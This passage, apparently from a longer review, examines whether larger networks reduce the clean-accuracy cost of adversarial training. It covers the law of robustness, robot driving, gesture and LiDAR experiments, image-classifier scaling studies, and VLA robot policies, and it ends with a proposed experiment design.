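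*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the theorem without the isoperimetry condition. The original theorem also measures input changes by their Euclidean length, while most attacks limit the change to each pixel. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law to hold for per-pixel limits but do not prove one.

### Why enough parameters do not guarantee a small loss

The law sets a minimum network size for a smooth fit, but it doesn't guarantee that training a network above that size will produce one. The larger network can still represent every jagged function that a smaller one can.

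A smooth fit also need not be accurate on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough by placing a smooth bump at each training example:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n g(\|x-x_i\|)\,y_i,\qquad g(0)=1,\quad g(a)=0 \text{ for } a\ge 1 .$$

When inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, almost any two are more than 1 apart. The function therefore fits every training label and outputs zero on almost every new input. A robot with this policy would reproduce the demonstrated actions exactly, even under small perturbations, but stand still on almost any other input.

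A small network can also avoid the requirement by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that training could stop once the error reaches the noise level. In imitation learning, the noise includes differences between demonstrators, which a policy does not have to reproduce if it learns their average movement.

Making a model larger cannot remove a loss that comes from the data. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier of any size with 99% clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy.

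Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. In an earlier study on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters, if the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150 rather than the full 784, one for each pixel. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as robust networks had at the time. The estimate depends mostly on the guessed effective dimension.

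### Simulated driving in four conditions

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner and colleagues asked whether larger networks and other improvements would change the poor results of the 2021 trials on a mobile robot. They trained 456 models for three tasks, varying the size, architecture, activation function, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and training method.

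The first task was to steer a car from camera images. A human driver recorded the training data on a test track in summer and winter, and the networks learned to predict the curvature of the road. Lechner and colleagues then let each network drive in a simulator built from real recordings. They ran 100 simulations each for summer, winter, autumn and night, and counted how often the car left the road. The training data did not include autumn or night.

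The baseline convolutional network had 440,000 parameters and the enlarged one 7.7 million. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had 2.0 million. Each was trained both in the standard way and adversarially, with adversarial budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

With large budgets, the enlarged network and the transformer crashed less often than the baseline in summer and winter, but none of these three drove safely. Most standard models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. Adversarial training made every architecture worse in autumn and at night, especially in autumn. Standard models had the best results over all four conditions.

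The driving results do not isolate the effect of size, because the enlarged network also adds to the baseline a convolutional layer and batch normalization, which rescales internal features during training. The transformer was among the best with about a quarter of the enlarged network's parameters, so architecture probably mattered too. Crash counts appear only in graphs, so the drops cannot be compared exactly.

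The autumn and night runs provide evidence about generalization that the manipulation studies lack. The adversary changed each pixel only slightly, yet adversarial training lowered the car's clean performance in conditions that were not in its training data. This result is consistent with the limited-data explanation.

### Gesture recognition at six sizes

The second task was to recognize the gestures that switch a mobile robot on and off. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of six pretrained networks on about 1,800 images, with five random seeds each. They measured clean accuracy on 459 newly collected images that resemble what the robot would see in use, and robust accuracy on the original validation set under an attack of 8/255.

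Some models were also trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images. It favours weights whose loss rises only slowly when they change. The table gives clean accuracy for the vision transformers. Models in the adversarial columns were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Transformer | Standard | Adversarial with AWP | Drop in points | Drop without AWP | Shortfall with AWP from the best standard model |
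|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 22 million parameters | 94.1% | 66.6% | 27.5 | 53.0 | 27.5 |
| Base, 86 million | 82.3% | 80.0% | 2.3 | 27.7 | 14.1 |
| Large, 304 million | 85.9% | 88.9% | −3.0 | 38.7 | 5.2 |

With AWP, the drop disappears as the transformers grow. Variation between seeds gives margins of about ±5 points for the small model, ±12 for the base model and ±4 for the large one. The difference between the smallest and largest models is therefore much larger than chance would explain, but the large model's 3-point gain could be due to chance. Robust accuracy also rose with size, from 61.4% to 76.0% and then 89.7%.

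Part of the trend comes from the standard models, because the two larger transformers had much lower clean accuracy than the small one. Lechner and colleagues used one learning rate for all sizes, and large networks may have overfitted such a small data set. The last column removes this effect by comparing every robust model with the small standard transformer, which had the highest clean accuracy. The shortfall still shrinks with size, but for the largest model it is 5.2 points, with a margin of about ±4.

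The trend also depends on AWP. Without it, the large transformer lost more than the base one at the same budget. Lechner and colleagues report no models trained with AWP on standard images, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from AWP simply helping large networks generalize better.

The ResNets, which are convolutional networks, did not improve with size. At 8/255 with AWP, the ResNets with 24, 43 and 58 million parameters had clean accuracies of 41.4%, 41.7% and 41.7%. Of the 459 test images, 190 show no command, so a network that always predicts "idle" would score 41.4%. The ResNets' robust accuracies were 44% to 48%, close to the 45% of images in the original data set that are idle. A robot using the larger ResNets would almost never respond to its operator, with or without an attack.

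Even in this failure, the drop appears to shrink with size, but only because the larger models' standard versions were less accurate. The drop was 52.1 points for the smallest ResNet and 44.2 and 45.5 points for the larger ones. The same thing happened at a budget of 2/255, where all three ResNets had about 76% clean accuracy after adversarial training but their drops were 17.5, 9.8 and 11.4 points. A smaller drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the robust model is better.

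The new experiment also helps explain the 2021 failure. The earlier vision network, trained at 2/255 with most of its layers frozen, under attack was about as accurate as guessing. When Lechner and colleagues trained all layers of the same type of network at that budget, it resisted the stronger 8/255 attack on 55.3% of validation images.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to clean accuracy outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude. The driving and ResNet results fit this conclusion, but the large transformer with AWP does not. It lost 5.2 points of clean accuracy and gained 88.9 points of robust accuracy compared with the best standard model. A stronger attack might reduce that gain, because the test used an iterative attack similar to the one used in training. The test also measured accuracy on separate images, not the robot's performance.

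### Certified LiDAR navigation

The third task is the cleanest comparison of sizes because only the width of the network changes. Each network takes 541 laser distances as input. Certified training uses the same safety levels as in 2021, and level 3 is the strictest.

With 2,705 training samples of 541 readings each, $nd$ is about 1.46 million, so the four widths range from a quarter of that number to almost four times it. The table gives validation accuracy and its drop in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

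| Parameters | Parameters divided by $nd$ | Standard training | Drop at safety level 2 | Drop at safety level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360,000 | 0.25 | 83.2% | 6.9 | 31.4 |
| 1.4 million | 0.96 | 84.7% | 7.9 | 31.9 |
| 3.2 million | 2.2 | 83.9% | 7.8 | 30.6 |
| 5.7 million | 3.9 | 85.2% | 6.7 | 31.3 |

The widest network has 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest, but its accuracy drops by almost the same amount. At level 2, certified accuracy rose by 2.2 points from the narrowest to the widest network, which Lechner and colleagues describe as a benefit of width. Standard accuracy also rose, by 2.0 points. Because results vary between seeds, the level 2 drops are uncertain by about ±4 to ±6 points, which could hide a modest effect of size. At level 3, the margins are at most about ±2.5 points, and the drop is nearly the same at every width. At level 1, the three wider networks lost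 between 6.1 and 6.5 points.

These results are consistent with the law of robustness, which says that robustness requires a large network but does not guarantee that a large enough network will be robust. The large safety regions and loose interval bounds may also cause losses that extra width cannot fix. But the results show that increasing the number of parameters past $nd$, counted literally, does not always reduce the loss. No certified network reached the 80% validation accuracy that Lechner and colleagues consider necessary for acceptable driving.

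### Size, data and computation in image classifiers

Researchers have run much larger experiments on image classifiers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained vision transformers on up to a billion images. They reduced the computation by starting with small images and weak attacks, then fine-tuning briefly at full resolution with stronger attacks. Some of their runs differ from one another in only one factor, apart from small differences in resolution and attack steps. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size.

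| Model | Training images | Low-resolution samples processed | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, 1.3 million | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | Same | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | Same | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | With ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | Same | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
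| ViT-H | Same | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | With LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | With DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, the two increases in size added 3.5 points of clean accuracy. Changing only the data and the length of training for ViT-L added 5.7 points. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points on the small data set but by 2.2 on ImageNet-21K with longer training, so a larger model may need more data before it becomes more robust.

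After further fine-tuning, ViT-H and the still larger ViT-g, which has a billion parameters, both reached 83.9% clean accuracy. Their robust accuracies under AutoAttack were 69.8% and 71.0%, a difference within the sampling error for 5,000 images. Both are more accurate and more robust than the best ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard that Bunzel analysed. Both also have fewer than the 10 billion parameters that Bubeck and Sellke suggested for good robust models, though their law would not apply if these networks never fitted the noise in the training labels.

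The table cannot show whether the drop shrinks with model size, because Wang and colleagues did not train the same transformers without an adversary, and a standard ViT-H would probably also outperform a standard ViT-B. The gap to the best standard ImageNet model, at 91.0%, has narrowed from the leaderboard's 12.2 points to 7.1, but data, schedule and size all contributed. In Bunzel's comparisons by architecture, robust ImageNet models ranged from 20.5 points below their standard counterparts to 0.4 points above, which suggests how much training recipes matter.

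Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which they attribute to scaling up both the model and a set of generated images. They also found that the loss could oscillate during training and lead to overfitting, so a large run can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's capacity.

Scaling laws on CIFAR-10 put numbers on the separate contributions of size and data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 300 million generated images. For generated images of ideal quality, they fitted

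$$L(N,D)=0.48+\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}},$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. Starting from 30 million parameters and 10 million images, ten times as many parameters would raise robust accuracy by about 3.4 points, according to their conversion from loss to accuracy. Ten times as many images would raise it by about 7.5 points.

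A larger model can even do worse when computation is fixed, because it trains on fewer images. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million and used the same training computation, by about a point of robust accuracy. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 93.11%. The best model, which had more than four times as many parameters (366 million) and used more computation, reached 93.68%, only 0.6 points higher.

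The same study found a source of error that increasing model size cannot fix. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 test images on which attacks fooled the best model, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some of these showed an object of another class. Early evidence suggests that attacks during training also create such images. The network then learns wrong labels, and a larger network may learn them just as well.

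Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with 36 to 266 million parameters. The best robust accuracy grew only as the 0.01 power of computation, so ten times the computation would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Without generated images, the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging caused much of the variation in robust accuracy. Model size mattered more when the training set included a million generated images.

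More parameters do not always help, and their placement in the network can matter. *GRAPE* (2026) cites an earlier study of adversarially trained networks in which shrinking the last stage sometimes improved robustness.

Other studies find clearer benefits of size, but without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared released vision models under random changes, masks and image corruptions. The attacks' success rate fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. These disturbances can all be made without searching for inputs that fool a particular model, and the result does not show how much clean accuracy is lost to robust training.

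*Dithering Defense* (2026) measures clean loss at several model sizes. Its defence reduces each image to a few colour levels before a pretrained transformer processes it. On an image-retrieval task, the strongest version lowered clean performance by 7.3 points for the smallest transformer and by 0.3 points for one with 300 million parameters. Larger pretrained models may tolerate altered images better, which could also help them during adversarial training. Without the defence, however, they were as vulnerable to attack as small ones.

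Larger models might also need less extra data to become robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studied models that learn a synthetic task from examples in their input. The number of additional examples they needed under attack grew with the square of the attack's strength, and more slowly for models with greater capacity. Nobody has shown the same relationship for robot demonstrations.

### Comparing SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA

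Robust training results exist for VLA models of quite different sizes, so it is tempting to arrange them as a scaling curve.

| Model | Approximate parameters | Robust training | Change in clean success, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | Random colour changes | −8.2 to +0.4 on three suites |
| π0 | 3 billion | Worst-case action noise, with pixel noise and other input changes | −0.5 |
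| π0 | 3 billion | Encoder tuning against patches | −2.0, mean of two suites |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | Encoder tuning against patches | −2.4, mean of two suites |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | Encoder tuning against patches | −0.7, mean of two suites |

The smallest model has the largest single drop, but its training was also the least similar to the others', because Watanabe and colleagues used random colour changes and froze the visual encoder. The encoder-tuning rows are more comparable, since they come from one laboratory and use the same type of attack. In those rows, π0 lost slightly less than the larger OpenVLA, and OpenVLA-OFT lost less than OpenVLA, which is about the same size. The sampling margin on OpenVLA's mean drop is about ±4 points, so none of these differences is reliable.

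The models also differ in their pretraining data, and they produce actions differently, which changes the adversary's task. Guo and colleagues let the adversary move π0's continuous actions by up to 1.5% of their range. OpenVLA divides each range into 256 bins and predicts a bin, so for that model they kept the perturbed action within the original bin or one next to it, which limits the change to less than 0.8% of the range. The adversary also maximizes squared error for π0 but cross-entropy for OpenVLA.

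The same patch would be harder for some models to resist than for others. Xu and colleagues varied the patch from 2% to 10% of the image and found that failures rose with patch size for all the VLA models they tested. If one model almost always fails with a 5% patch and another still sometimes succeeds, hardening them may require changing their weights by different amounts.

### The missing experiment

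*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compares robot policies with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters under standard training and reports average success rates of 61%, 75% and 79% on four real-robot tasks. Because success varies with size even without adversarial training, each adversarially trained policy needs a standard control of the same size. If an adversarially trained 10-billion-parameter version succeeded 75% of the time, it would match the standard 5-billion-parameter version but would have lost 4 percentage points relative to the standard 10-billion-parameter version.

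The length of training can change the apparent benefit of model size. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), policies built on models with 2 billion and 552 billion parameters learned LIBERO tasks from five demonstrations each. On the Goal suite, the larger policy led by 44.4 points after 2,000 training steps and by 9.8 after 20,000. If an adversarial version of this experiment stopped early, slow learning could look like a permanent loss. The two models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

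The training recipe also matters. *LAP* (2026) trained policies with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Prediction error on held-out data fell steadily with size when the policies used the paper's own method, which describes robot actions in language. With a reproduction of the π0.5 recipe, the error stopped falling and then rose as size increased.

No published study appears to have trained one family of VLA models at several sizes both with and without an adversary. Such a study could use a family like that of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, with the same pretraining data and action head at every size. Each size would need a standard policy, one trained adversarially and one trained with random augmentation. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each policy, since the gesture results show that a poorly tuned standard model can hide a loss of clean success. All policies should train until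 clean success stops rising.

A large model might keep its clean success only because the attack used in training was too weak to change it. Researchers should therefore optimize new attacks against every finished policy and vary how much computation those attacks use. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that experiments with fixed computation and only a few model sizes support limited conclusions. Training each model size with several perturbation budgets would give a curve of clean against robust success for each size, and researchers could then compare the drops in clean success at equal robustness.

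The clean tests should include new objects and instructions, and tasks on which the standard policies succeed perhaps 75% of the time, to avoid a ceiling effect. Comparing the drops at two model sizes involves four success rates, so at 75% success, a margin of error of ±3 points on the difference between the drops takes about 3,200 independent episodes per policy. Variation between training runs widens that margin. If success varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, five seeds per policy would leave a margin of about ±3.5 points even with unlimited episodes.
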